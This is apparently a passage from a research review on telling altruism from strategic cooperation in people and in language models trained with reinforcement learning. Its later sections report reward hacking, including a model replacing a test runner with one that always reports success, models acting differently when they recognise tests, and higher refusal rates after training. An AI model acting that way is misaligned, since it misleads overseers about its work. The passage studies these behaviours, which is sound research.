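Other experiments have found much less cooperation between strangers. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) reported rates approaching zero in one-shot sessions. The payoffs may explain part of the difference, since the amount a player gives up to help a partner varies between experiments. In Andreoni and Miller's game, a player with the linear preference from the first section needs a weight of 0.5 to cooperate with a defector and about 0.7 to cooperate with a cooperator. People with a weight of 0.3 would defect in that game but cooperate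 in one where helping required a small enough sacrifice.

Friedman and Oprea also show why the last moment matters more than the average over the game. Their participants played for 60 seconds and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. In most cases the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent, although everyone knew when the game would end. When the researchers divided play into eight rounds, the rate was less than half as high. Embrey and colleagues explain that when a player can react immediately, the partner has little to gain from defecting first. A selfish player can therefore cooperate for most of a game with a known end.

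### Plans for the last round and for every other round

Even defection in the last round does not prove that earlier cooperation was selfish, because someone who is happy to cooperate with cooperators may defect if they expect their partner to. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) presents a way to remove this doubt.

Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved before the other. After each round, another followed with probability 0.6. Nobody knew whether a round would be the last, but everyone submitted one choice in case it was and another in case it was not. The second mover also chose separately for the case where the first mover cooperated and the case where the first mover defected. When second movers chose how to respond to cooperation in the last round, they therefore didn't have to guess what their partner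 had done and couldn't gain any future benefit by cooperating.

Sixty people took part in this version, half of them as second movers. The table shows the plans that second movers submitted.

| Plan | While the game continues | In the last round | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defects | Defects | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copies the first mover | Defects | 33% |
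| Strong reciprocity | Copies the first mover | Copies the first mover | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates | Under 5% |
| Other | Varies | Varies | 13% |

Across both roles, players chose to cooperate 48 per cent of the time for rounds that were not the last and 15 per cent for the last. Reputation building accounted for 57 per cent of the second movers' cooperative actions. Two other groups learned before each round whether it was the last and then simply played it. They behaved much the same, so asking players for plans did not seem to distort their choices.

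Reuben and Suetens conclude that most cooperation in repeated games is strategic. However, their payoffs make cooperating with a cooperator in the last round a demanding test of altruism. A second mover who does so gets 22 points instead of 33, and the partner gets 22 instead of 10. Giving up 11 points to provide 12 requires a welfare weight of about 0.92. Helping a defector requires a weight of only 0.28, since the second mover gives up 5 points to provide 18. Yet second movers planned to cooperate with a defector in the last round only 6 per cent of the time. Most of them therefore had a weight below 0.28, or cared only about partners who had treated them well.

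Reuben and Suetens compare two situations within the same game, with the same payoffs and the same partner. This is an advantage over the method of Dreber and colleagues, who compared repeated play with giving in a dictator game and found little connection. People may behave differently in those two games for reasons unrelated to motive.

*Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (Reuben and Suetens, 2018) describes a later experiment in which people returned favours only while the game continued, even though the games were designed to make this a mistake for anyone trying to maximise their own payoff. An agent that stops cooperating in the last round may therefore be following a rule of thumb about when cooperation raises its payoff, without having calculated that it does so in this game.

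### Favours that cost one player and help the other

Another way to separate foresight from altruism is to vary what the partner gains. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) uses a game in which the computer proposes a pair of payoffs each round. The sum is always positive, but one player may lose points. If both players approve, they receive the payoffs, and if either vetoes, both get zero. A player who approves their own loss does the partner a favour, which the partner may return later.

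Three motives lead to different choices:

- An altruist weighs the loss against the partner's gain. With w = 0.5, a player should veto a loss of 20 points that gives the partner 30, but approve it if the partner gets 90.
- A selfish player who looks ahead approves any loss up to a limit, which rises with the discount factor. The partner's gain makes no difference. If the limit is 25, the player approves both of the proposals above.
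- A player who rewards past kindness approves larger losses for a partner who has accepted large losses before.

In two of the four versions of the experiment, the researchers told players when they were in the last round. A selfish player should veto every loss in that round.

Cabral and colleagues statistically analysed the choices of 132 participants and classed 74.2 per cent as strictly selfish, 19.2 per cent as having some concern for the partner's payoff, and 3.7 per cent as responding to past kindness. In the version published in 2014, they still attribute behaviour mainly to selfish foresight, but add that past kindness affects it more subtly. Because the histories cover only about ten rounds per game, a weak concern for others would be hard to distinguish from noise, so the selfish share may be too high.

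### Cooperation that neither motive explains

These experiments treat cooperation as the sum of a strategic part and a social part, so that removing one leaves the other. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, found a case where this doesn't work. Pairs twice played a trust game, in which one player can return the other's trust. Some pairs knew from the start that they would meet again, while others were surprised by the second meeting. The surprised pairs cooperated more in total. Subtracting their cooperation rate from that of the other pairs would therefore imply that strategy produced a negative amount of cooperation. One explanation for the result is that a kind act means less to someone who suspects a selfish reason for it.

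Cox et al. showed first movers how their partners had played in earlier games, so a selfish partner could no longer pass for a kind one. Unexpectedly, cooperation was higher than when the histories were hidden. According to Embrey and colleagues, the results fit a simple model in which players follow tit-for-tat until a round they have chosen in advance, then defect, without reasoning about what the partner will do. Cooperation that remains without a reputational incentive therefore need not come from kindness.

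Some cooperation may come from confusion. In the robot-partner experiment by Duffy and colleagues, neither concern for the partner nor doubt about its strategy could affect participants' choices. In the 2026 version of the study, only 1 to 3 per cent of participants played exactly as a rational selfish player would, and 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. Without a computer partner for comparison, a researcher could easily mistake these errors for altruism or selfishness.

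People also learn from the payoffs they happen to receive. Embrey and colleagues describe a study by Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth in which players of ten-round games gradually learned to cooperate early and defect late. Players learned more slowly when the researchers made payoffs random but kept the averages the same. Someone who cooperates in a single round may not have learned yet that defecting pays more.

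Slow learning is less likely to explain cooperation among people who have had a lot of practice. Embrey and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Cooperation mostly stabilised after the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them significantly. By the end they had seen hundreds of last rounds, so confusion about the incentives seems an unlikely cause, although persistent habit is still possible.

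### Language models with altruistic and selfish roles

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 roles such as "selfless philanthropist" or "cunning strategist" and had it play a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. Each role was cooperative, altruistic, competitive, selfish or a neutral control. In the dilemma, the model played against four programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one starting with cooperation and the other with defection.

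The researchers created 450 simulated participants by combining the roles with random variations in the prompt, such as the names of the options, their order and whether the text was in capitals. They also swapped the labels for cooperation and defection in some prompts, so that a preference for one label would tend to cancel out.

The model cooperated and gave most in the altruistic and cooperative roles, less in the control, and least in the selfish and competitive roles. It also cooperated more in the repeated game than in the dictator game, and in the altruistic and cooperative roles it responded to how its partner played.

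A purely altruistic player could produce these last two results, even though they look like signs of strategy. In this version of the dilemma, the payoffs are 7 for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 5, so it requires a weight of at least 0.4 on the partner's payoff. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's payoff by 3 and raises the partner's by 4, so it requires at least 0.75. Giving in the standard dictator game requires at least 1. A player with a weight of 0.5 and no interest in the future would therefore cooperate with cooperators, defect against defectors and give nothing as a dictator.

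The instructions also differed: the dilemma prompt told the model to earn "as much money as possible", while the dictator prompt said "money for yourself", wording that may have discouraged giving. The main measure in the dilemma was the share of all six rounds in which the model cooperated, so it does not separate the last round from earlier ones, where cooperating could still raise the model's later earnings.

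Phelps and Russell tested whether a model can turn a description of a motive into suitable choices, and GPT-3.5 partly could. Because they prompted it to act consistently with its role, their results give little information about what it would do without a role or what it would learn from training on a particular reward.

### The last move of a centipede game

A more recent study, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026), includes something close to a last-round test. In its centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, and the player who takes gets 75 per cent of it. At the sixth and last turn, taking gives that player 180 points and the other player 60.

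If the player passes at the last turn, the players split the pot equally in the "fair-end" version of the game and get nothing in the "zero-end" version. By the backward reasoning described in the first section, selfish players should take at the first turn in both versions.

The last turn of the fair-end version tests for a social preference, because a player who passes loses points and has no later move to win them back. The zero-end version is a check on this test. Passing on its last turn hurts both players, so an altruist and an egoist should both take, and only a player who passes out of habit or misunderstands the rules should pass.

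Saponara and colleagues tested eight language models with their reasoning modes switched off. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end version, including at the last turn. In the zero-end version, it became much more likely to take in the second half of the game. This suggests that GPT-5.1 was responding to the outcomes rather than just repeating "pass". Its successor GPT-5.4 always took from the third turn onwards. Most of the other models also behaved similarly in the two versions, but the different endings did affect the human participants.

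The researchers then gave each model a real person's answers to a Social Value Orientation questionnaire, along with the resulting score, and told the model to act accordingly. Higher scores led to less taking at every turn except the last turn of the zero-end game. There, the probability of taking stayed above 80 per cent and rose slightly with the score, as it should for a player who cares about both payoffs.

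The models could therefore work out what a given preference implies in a new game. But their questionnaire scores without such a prompt did not predict how they played, and often changed when the researchers reversed the order of the answers. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the models can choose according to a described preference without having a stable preference of their own.

A match with human behaviour doesn't establish that a model understood the game either. GPT-5.4 Mini passed the experiment's comprehension test less than 23 per cent of the time, but when given people's questionnaire answers, it came closer than any other model to human play in the fair-end game.

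### Problems with testing trained agents

A trained agent may ignore an announcement that a round is the last. Under joint-welfare reward, cooperating adds 2 points to the total in every round, including the last, so training gives the agent no reason to learn what the announcement means. Even an egoist gains little by learning it. Against tit-for-tat in a ten-round version of the example game, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, and defecting only in the last round earns 31.

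An experimenter can check for this problem by giving the same test to an agent that was trained on its own payoff, with a reciprocating partner and a visible round number. If that agent also cooperates to the end, the test cannot detect selfish motives in this setting. A model may also read the announcement correctly but doubt it. Playing several short games in a row that each end when announced would give it a reason to believe the next announcement.

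One-shot games have a related weakness. Cabral and colleagues mention that people may bring habits from their everyday relationships into the laboratory, where those habits no longer benefit them. Similarly, an agent trained only on repeated games may treat a single round as the start of a long game, so if it cooperates, it may be making its usual first move.

The computer-partner test may not mean the same thing for a trained model as for a person. Tennant and colleagues trained their model against a tit-for-tat program, and the utilitarian reward included that program's points. If the model had learned to value its partner's points, it would value a program's points too, so telling it that the partner is a computer would not remove its motive to cooperate. A better version of the test sets the computer's payoffs to zero in the table, which leaves an agent that maximises the total payoff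 with no reason to cooperate.

Language models may also recognise the test. Piche and colleagues left out the game's name, but this may not prevent recognition, because a prompt about a stranger, a single round and a table of payoffs is easy to identify. A model might then defect because that is the textbook answer, or act generously because it treats the question as a test of character. It can therefore look more selfish or more altruistic than it is in ordinary use.

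How the experimenter describes the exercise can change a model's answers. Saponara and colleagues gave models the questionnaire in two ways, asking them either to choose for themselves or to predict what a participant would choose. GPT-5.4's answers moved from self-interested to prosocial, although the allocations were the same. Hiding the game inside an ordinary task would make it harder to recognise, but a realistic story can introduce other people whose interests the payoffs don't count, as in the moral versions of the games that Backmann and colleagues used.

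None of the studies discussed so far ran the whole set of tests on a model trained on joint reward. Piche and colleagues changed the partner, and their summed-reward agents kept giving coins to greedy players. A patient, self-interested agent that recognised such a partner would have stopped. Tennant and colleagues used partners that moved at random, but their model's failure in Defective Coordination suggests it had learned a habit rather than a concern for the total reward.

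Suppose a model trained on joint reward cooperates with a stranger in a single round but defects when the experimenter sets the stranger's payoffs to zero, with the action names shuffled in both cases. This would be stronger evidence of a social preference, because neither planning for future rounds nor a habit of picking an action by its name would explain both choices. The model might still be following a learned rule about the numbers in the payoff table.

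## Testing whether the change carries over to other tasks

Researchers can learn more about an agent's motive from tasks with different rules, such as dividing money or answering a questionnaire, because the agent can't apply a rule about payoff-table numbers to a task without a table. Tit-for-tat also doesn't apply to a dictator game, where the partner never moves, but a welfare weight applies wherever the agent's choice affects someone else. If training on one game has raised that weight, the agent should also give more in the dictator game, whereas learning only a strategy should leave its giving unchanged. Switching to another payoff table is a weaker test because the format and the kind of answer hardly change.

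Even transfer to a very different task doesn't prove that a preference has changed. Training may also have given a language model a warmer tone, a different character or a habit of recognising tests, any of which can affect its answers in new tasks. But a real preference may not carry over if the model doesn't realise that its choice in the new task affects anyone.

### Selfish training in one game

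Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a language model to maximise its own payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model learned to defect because defecting earned a higher payoff against its cooperative opponent. They then tested the model on the dictator game, the Social Value Orientation measure and a questionnaire about narcissism. It was consistently more selfish and individualistic on these tasks than it had been before training.

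Jiao and colleagues conclude that narrow training can shift a model's underlying social preferences. Their result shows that selfishness can spread beyond the training game, but not how far, because the abstract gives only the direction of the shift. A habit of exploiting cooperative opponents would not explain the spread, since the recipient in a dictator game does nothing the model could exploit, but a habit of treating every prompt with numbers as a contest for points might explain it.

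### How the SVO measure works

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a version of the SVO measure with six items. Each item offers nine ways to allocate points to oneself and another person. In one item, the options run from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. In another, the chooser always gets 85 and decides whether the other person gets 15, 85 or something in between. The score is an angle:

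SVO = arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)].

A score above 57.15° counts as altruistic, and one between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial. A score between −12.04° and 22.45° is individualistic, and anything lower is competitive, meaning that the person gives up points to stay ahead.

The altruist from the first section, with a welfare weight of 0.5, averages about 84 points for itself and 76 for the other person over the six items. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 34 and 26, which gives an angle of 37°. The scores below come from the same calculation for other weights, assuming the player has the linear preference from the first section and makes no mistakes.

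| Welfare weight w | SVO score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8° to 8° | Individualistic |
| Above 0, up to about 0.4 | 8° | Individualistic |
| About 0.45 to 0.9 | 37° | Prosocial |
| 1 | Around 45° | Prosocial |
| About 1.1 to 2.3 | 53° | Prosocial |
| Above about 2.3 | 61° | Altruistic |

A selfish player's score varies because in one item the chooser gets 85 whichever option it picks. A player with w = 0 gives up nothing by being kind there, so it may choose any of the nine options. A model's score could therefore fall from 8° to −8° without any change in what it would give up for someone else.

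The measure also misses moderate concern for others. A player with w = 0.2 scores 8°, and a selfish player can get the same score. Training could raise a model's w from 0 to 0.3 without changing its score.

A player who wants equal shares and doesn't care about the total also scores 37°. That score alone therefore can't show whether a model trained on joint-welfare reward has learned to care about the total, as it should have. The *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider* has an optional second set of items that distinguish people who prefer equality from people who prefer the largest joint gain.

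A score is useful only if it predicts behaviour. Saponara and colleagues note that people with higher SVO scores cooperate more in the centipede game. As the previous section describes, language models' scores did not predict their play and often changed with the order of the answers. A researcher who finds a lower score after training should therefore repeat the measure with the answers in reverse order before treating the drop as a change of preference.

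### What a narcissism questionnaire adds

The third task used a questionnaire from *Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry* (Back, Küfner and colleagues, 2013), with 18 statements about oneself. Half are about admiration, which covers charming behaviour, a grandiose view of oneself and a wish to be unique. The other half are about rivalry, which covers aggression, looking down on others and striving for supremacy.

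A fall in the welfare weight doesn't predict higher scores on this questionnaire. A player with w = 0 ignores other people's payoffs, but this gives it no reason to think itself special. It also has no reason to want a rival to fail, because wanting that would require a negative weight.

Higher narcissism after selfish training fits a change of persona better. On this account, a language model has learned from human text to imitate many kinds of people, and training it on selfish choices makes it answer more like the kind of person who would make them. In human psychology, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism form the "Dark Triad" and tend to occur together. If a model has learned this association from its training text, reinforcing one trait could strengthen the others. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, use narrow fine-tuning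 to reproduce these antisocial traits in language models.

### Separating the reward from the training

Jiao and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before training. That comparison can't separate the effect of a selfish reward from the effect of reinforcement learning on a numerical game, whatever the reward. The second effect is plausible because *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five families in six games, including the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma, and found that the reasoning models cooperated less. Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where no other player has a payoff.

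For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, the study compared each model with its extended reasoning on and off, so any difference within each pair comes from calculating before answering. Training on a numerical game could teach a model to calculate more, and it might then give less in a dictator game even if it was never rewarded for selfishness.

A better control would train copies of one model with different rewards and keep the rest of the procedure the same. It would also help to separate the reward from the behaviour that the reward produces, since an individual reward can teach cooperation and a joint-welfare reward can teach a model to refuse a favour. Four training runs would do this:

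| Reward | Training game | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Prisoner's dilemma with a partner who always cooperates | To defect |
| Own payoff, counting later rounds | Prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner | To cooperate |
| Sum of payoffs | Prisoner's dilemma with either partner | To cooperate |
| Sum of payoffs | A game where helping costs 3 points and gives the partner 1 | To refuse to help |

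Suppose the researchers then have all four models play a dictator game in which the recipient gets three points for each point the model gives up. If the models have learned to value what the reward measured, the two trained on the sum should give more than the other two. If acting helpfully in training makes a model more helpful elsewhere, the two that learned to cooperate should give more, including the one trained on the selfish reward.

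### Why joint-welfare reward needs its own test

Jiao and colleagues trained a model to be selfish, so their result doesn't show that a joint-welfare reward would make a model more generous. According to Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), most language models already favour equal splits in games like the dictator game. Such a model has more room to become more selfish than to become more generous.

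Joint-welfare training may also change the model less than selfish training does. In group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm described in the third section, a model learns from differences in score between several attempts at the same game. If it already cooperates in nearly every attempt, the scores barely differ and the updates are small. Selfish training has to undo this initial cooperation, so it produces large updates until the model defects.

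The standard dictator game is the wrong test for this reward because giving leaves the total payoff unchanged. A model that gives away half after joint-welfare training may have learned to split equally rather than to increase the total. A researcher needs games in which some gifts raise the total and others lower it.

The tests also need to control for wording, because Cook and colleagues found that choices shifted when they masked the social context. Training could make a model more or less likely to treat a prompt as a social situation, which would change its generosity even if its concern for others stayed the same.

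### Training on good conduct

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) has stronger controls, although it is about good conduct in conversations instead of payoffs in games. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits that they considered beneficial, such as truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations, each testing one trait in one of twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one example, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it is real. A good answer withdraws the claim and describes the remaining evidence accurately.

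These conversations made up 5 per cent of the training data, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement learning data. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on ordinary data. The researchers compared the two on 53 evaluations that other teams or earlier projects had built. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average advantage was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

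The researchers trained two more models to test transfer between subjects. The first was trained on trait conversations from every domain except health and science, and it still improved on health and mental health. The second was trained only on health conversations. Outside health, it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. One evaluation gives the model programming tasks that it can't solve honestly, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A rule for giving careful medical advice wouldn't cover software tests, so the training must have changed something more general. In a summary of the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues say the finding surprised them at first, and they compare it with an earlier result in which training on bad health advice made a model misbehave in many other areas.

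As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same trait conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model was significantly better on seven. Since both models had seen the same conversations, the difference came from the reward.

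Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations may be closer to the training than they look. A test of cheating in code and a test of truthfulness about medicine seem unrelated, but they may both depend on a tendency to be honest. They regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies lie behind many kinds of good conduct. Their evidence for such tendencies is modest. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107. A single factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance.

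Another result suggests that the training changed more than the model's values. The trait-trained model correctly answered 76.2 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 per cent for the baseline, and solved 30.5 per cent of a set of software engineering tasks, compared with 23.4 per cent. The researchers report these scores to show that the training didn't harm the model's abilities. Caring more about people's welfare wouldn't help a model fix software, so the training may have made its work more careful in general, which could also account for some of the improvement in accuracy and honesty.

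### Resistance to prompts and further training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how easily they could undo the improvement. In one experiment, they started each conversation with an instruction to play a certain role. The scores are averages over five evaluations of health and mental health.

| Model | No role | Harmful medical adviser | Role that breaks mental health rules | Careful medical adviser |
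|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.395 | 0.144 | 0.184 | 0.483 |
| Trait-trained | 0.455 | 0.336 | 0.423 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical role lowered the baseline's score by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. The careful role raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the trait-trained model and a model without any reinforcement learning to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Both got worse at the medical tasks, as intended. On three evaluations unrelated to health, the model without reinforcement learning dropped by 0.27 to 0.46, while the trait-trained model dropped by only 0.07 to 0.16. This comparison is weaker than the others because the model without reinforcement learning missed all of that training, not just the trait conversations. The researchers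 point out that a large amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary data might have had the same protective effect.

Persistence shows how firmly training has fixed a behaviour, but it is weak evidence about the motive, because a habit can be just as hard to remove. The small Gemma model in the fourth section kept writing its old action names after their meanings had been swapped, and nobody would take this as a sign that it cared about its partner. For a model trained on joint-welfare reward, it would be more useful to retrain it on selfish play in the original game and then check whether it still gives to others in other tasks. If giving declines along with cooperation, the two probably depend on something they share. If giving continues, the reason for it would still have to be found.

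### Reward hacking that stayed local

Reinforcement learning on a narrow behaviour doesn't always change a model broadly. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check its program. Earlier research had given reason to expect wider damage from such training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that models trained to imitate narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could start to give harmful advice and deceive people in unrelated conversations.

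Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on programming tasks with scoring systems that the models could exploit. They gave the models no examples of cheating and no documents about it, but both models found ways to cheat on their own. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before it began, and on some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

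The cheating carried over to programming tasks that were new to the models and to a test in which a model can cheat against a chess engine, but the models' answers to questions about their goals and values essentially did not change. On six tests of conduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, scores for misbehaviour stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed both before and after training. To try to provoke a wider change, the researchers told the models during training that cheating was completely unacceptable. The models soon went back to cheating, but their behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

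Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. A general drive to obtain reward should have increased cheating by fairly similar amounts wherever cheating earned reward. Instead, the models cheated readily in familiar settings and missed easy opportunities in others. In a maze task, they often didn't look for the scoring file, though they exploited it the few times they found it.

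The two researchers also mention less interesting explanations. They may have trained the models too briefly or with poor settings, and nearly all the tasks involved software. The models were probably capable of changing, because both became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate bad examples.

Task similarity may explain why these results differ from those of Jiao and colleagues. A prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game both involve choosing between amounts for two people, so selfishness only had to transfer between similar tasks. Cheating on a software test has much less in common with a conversation about one's values. The OpenAI study did find transfer between tasks about as different, but it rewarded a trait in varied and realistic conversations, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models were rewarded for whatever trick worked. Joint-welfare training in which a model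 repeatedly writes one of two action names looks more like the second case, so its effects might not extend far beyond the game. However, differences between the models and the training procedures could also explain the contrast.

### Rewarding moral reasoning

A developer can also reward a model for applying a moral principle to cases described in words. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on dilemmas with two options, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. They trained a separate model for each of three moral frameworks: utilitarianism, which aims for the most good; deontology, which is concerned with duties and prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which is concerned with character. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, had reasoned through each dilemma to decide which option each framework favoured.

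A choice that matched the framework earned 3 points, a mismatch lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model also earned 0.3 points for each of the framework's typical words in its reasoning, up to 2 points. A matching choice with none of these words still scored higher (3 points) than a mismatch with the full bonus (1 point). But utilitarian language in the model's reasoning is poor evidence of utilitarian motives, because training rewarded that language directly.

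After training on 119 dilemmas, the models faced 50 new ones with no mention of any framework.

| Framework | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The scores compare the three frameworks on a scale that widens the differences between them, so a score of 0.964 does not necessarily mean the model made the utilitarian choice 96 per cent of the time. The deontological model reached its best score halfway through training and then declined. An and Du used the test dilemmas to pick the best score, so 0.657 probably overstates what a developer would get in practice.

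A habit of choosing the second option could also explain part of the utilitarian result. Over the full set of 680 dilemmas, the first option fits deontology in 74.7 per cent of cases and utilitarianism in 58.5 per cent. If the frameworks differ only on the 171 dilemmas from which An and Du drew their training and test cases, the second option must be the utilitarian one in at least 64 per cent of those. A model that had only learned to prefer the second option would therefore look fairly utilitarian. Shuffling the options would expose such a habit.

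If the result passes that check, it will show that a model can learn a principle from about a hundred cases and apply it to new ones of the same kind. It won't tell us whether the utilitarian model would also give more in a dictator game or cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Social skill without social concern

A model may also do better in new social situations because it has become more skilful. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players have secret roles and use conversation and votes to try to work out who is on which side.

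What the models learned depended on the reward. When the researchers rewarded only winning, progress was unstable. In Werewolf, the share of games won peaked at 0.88 and ended at 0.38. A win depends on everyone's statements, votes and mistakes, so it gives little information about which of the model's own actions helped. Joint-welfare reward has the same weakness in large groups. Models rewarded only for winning did improve steadily when they always played the Assassin in Avalon. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying a particular opponent, so the result depends heavily on one judgement.

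Rewards for specific skills worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct guesses about which side each player was on, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from about 55 to 78 per cent in Avalon. Other models learned to influence votes. In another experiment, one model controlled all the villagers in nine-player Werewolf and was trained on a combination of these rewards. Nine other models, most of which it had not faced in training, then played the wolves, and it won between 72 and 96 per cent of its games against them.

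This is transfer to new opponents within the same game, and it has no clear connection with concern for others. In one of the experiments on influence, the trained player had to protect the werewolf by persuading the others to vote against an innocent player. The researchers warn against concluding that the models acquire human mental states.

Training on joint-welfare reward could teach a model to read its partners better or explain its proposals more clearly. It might then reach better agreements in a new negotiation without valuing the other side's payoff any more than before. A one-round dictator game with a silent recipient rules out this explanation, because the model decides the split alone and doesn't need to read or persuade anyone.

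### Controls for the rival explanations

Apart from skill, four explanations could account for broad changes after training. Each makes a prediction that an experimenter can check.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preference | Giving depends on how much it costs and how much the recipient gains | Vary both amounts, and include gifts that lower the total |
| Changed persona | Traits unrelated to other people's payoffs change too | Measure traits such as grandiosity and honesty |
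| Shift in tone | The wording changes more than the decisions | Score only the decisions, and train another model on the same prompts with a reward for friendly wording |
| Learned test-taking | The change shrinks when the task doesn't look like a test | Use requests from real users, or hide the choice inside ordinary work |

In the OpenAI study, the trait-trained model refused or partly refused 23.9 per cent of the requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. In everyday conversations the figures were 2.7 and 1.5 per cent. Greater caution could explain some of the improvement. But the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers looked only at cases in which neither model had refused.

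To check whether the model behaved better only when it recognised a test, they looked separately at 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. The trait-trained model was better on 14 of these, so the improvement was not limited to artificial tests. But the average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, while the overall average of 9.1 implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The model may behave somewhat better when it recognises a test, or the evaluations based on real traffic may have left less room for improvement.

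Behaving differently on tests is a more serious concern for Jiao and colleagues' result, because a language model could easily recognise all three of their tasks as tests. After training on a textbook game with a selfish reward, the model might answer selfishly whenever a task resembles a psychology experiment, but behave as before in ordinary work. A better test of how far the change extends would be to ask the model, in the middle of a longer task, to divide a budget between its own project and a colleague's.

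Persona and preference are harder to separate, because a generous character cares about other people by definition. A joint-welfare reward makes them easier to separate than most rewards would, because maximizing the total sometimes requires choices that a kind person might avoid. Suppose a model can gain 10 points by making someone else lose 6, and that person has done nothing to deserve the loss. Doing so raises the total by 4, so a model with w = 1 should do it. A model that had become kinder in the ordinary sense probably wouldn't.

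## Estimating how much an agent values others' payoffs

Asking an agent once whether it will give up some of its own payoff to benefit another player shows only whether its welfare weight is above or below one threshold. An experimenter can estimate the weight by repeating the choice with different gains for the recipient, then compare the estimates from before and after training.

### The point at which an agent starts to give

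Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit to give another player m units. If the agent values each unit the other player gains at w units of its own, it gives when w × m exceeds 1, which means when m exceeds 1/w.

| Units the recipient gets (m) | Selfish, w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | Joint welfare, w = 1 | Cue-follower that always picks "give" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Gives |
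| 1.5 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Gives | Gives |
| 3 | Keeps | Keeps | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| 6 | Keeps | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives |

An agent that keeps its unit when a gift would be multiplied by m = 1.5, but gives it when m = 3, places a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 on the other player's payoff. Testing values of m in smaller steps narrows this range. A joint-welfare agent switches at m = 1, because a gift lowers the total payoff when m is below 1. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a dictator game of this kind, in which each dollar passed becomes 25 cents.

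The cue-follower has no switching point. On these four choices it could be mistaken for an agent with a weight above 2, but it would also give at m = 0, where the recipient gets nothing and no weight makes giving worthwhile. These choices can't distinguish a selfish agent from a spiteful one with a negative weight, since both always keep everything.

### Varying the price for human givers

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave 176 economics students a series of dictator games. In each game, the student split 40 to 100 tokens with a recipient. A token could be worth 1 to 4 points to the student and a different number to the recipient. All the students made eight of these choices, and 34 made three more.

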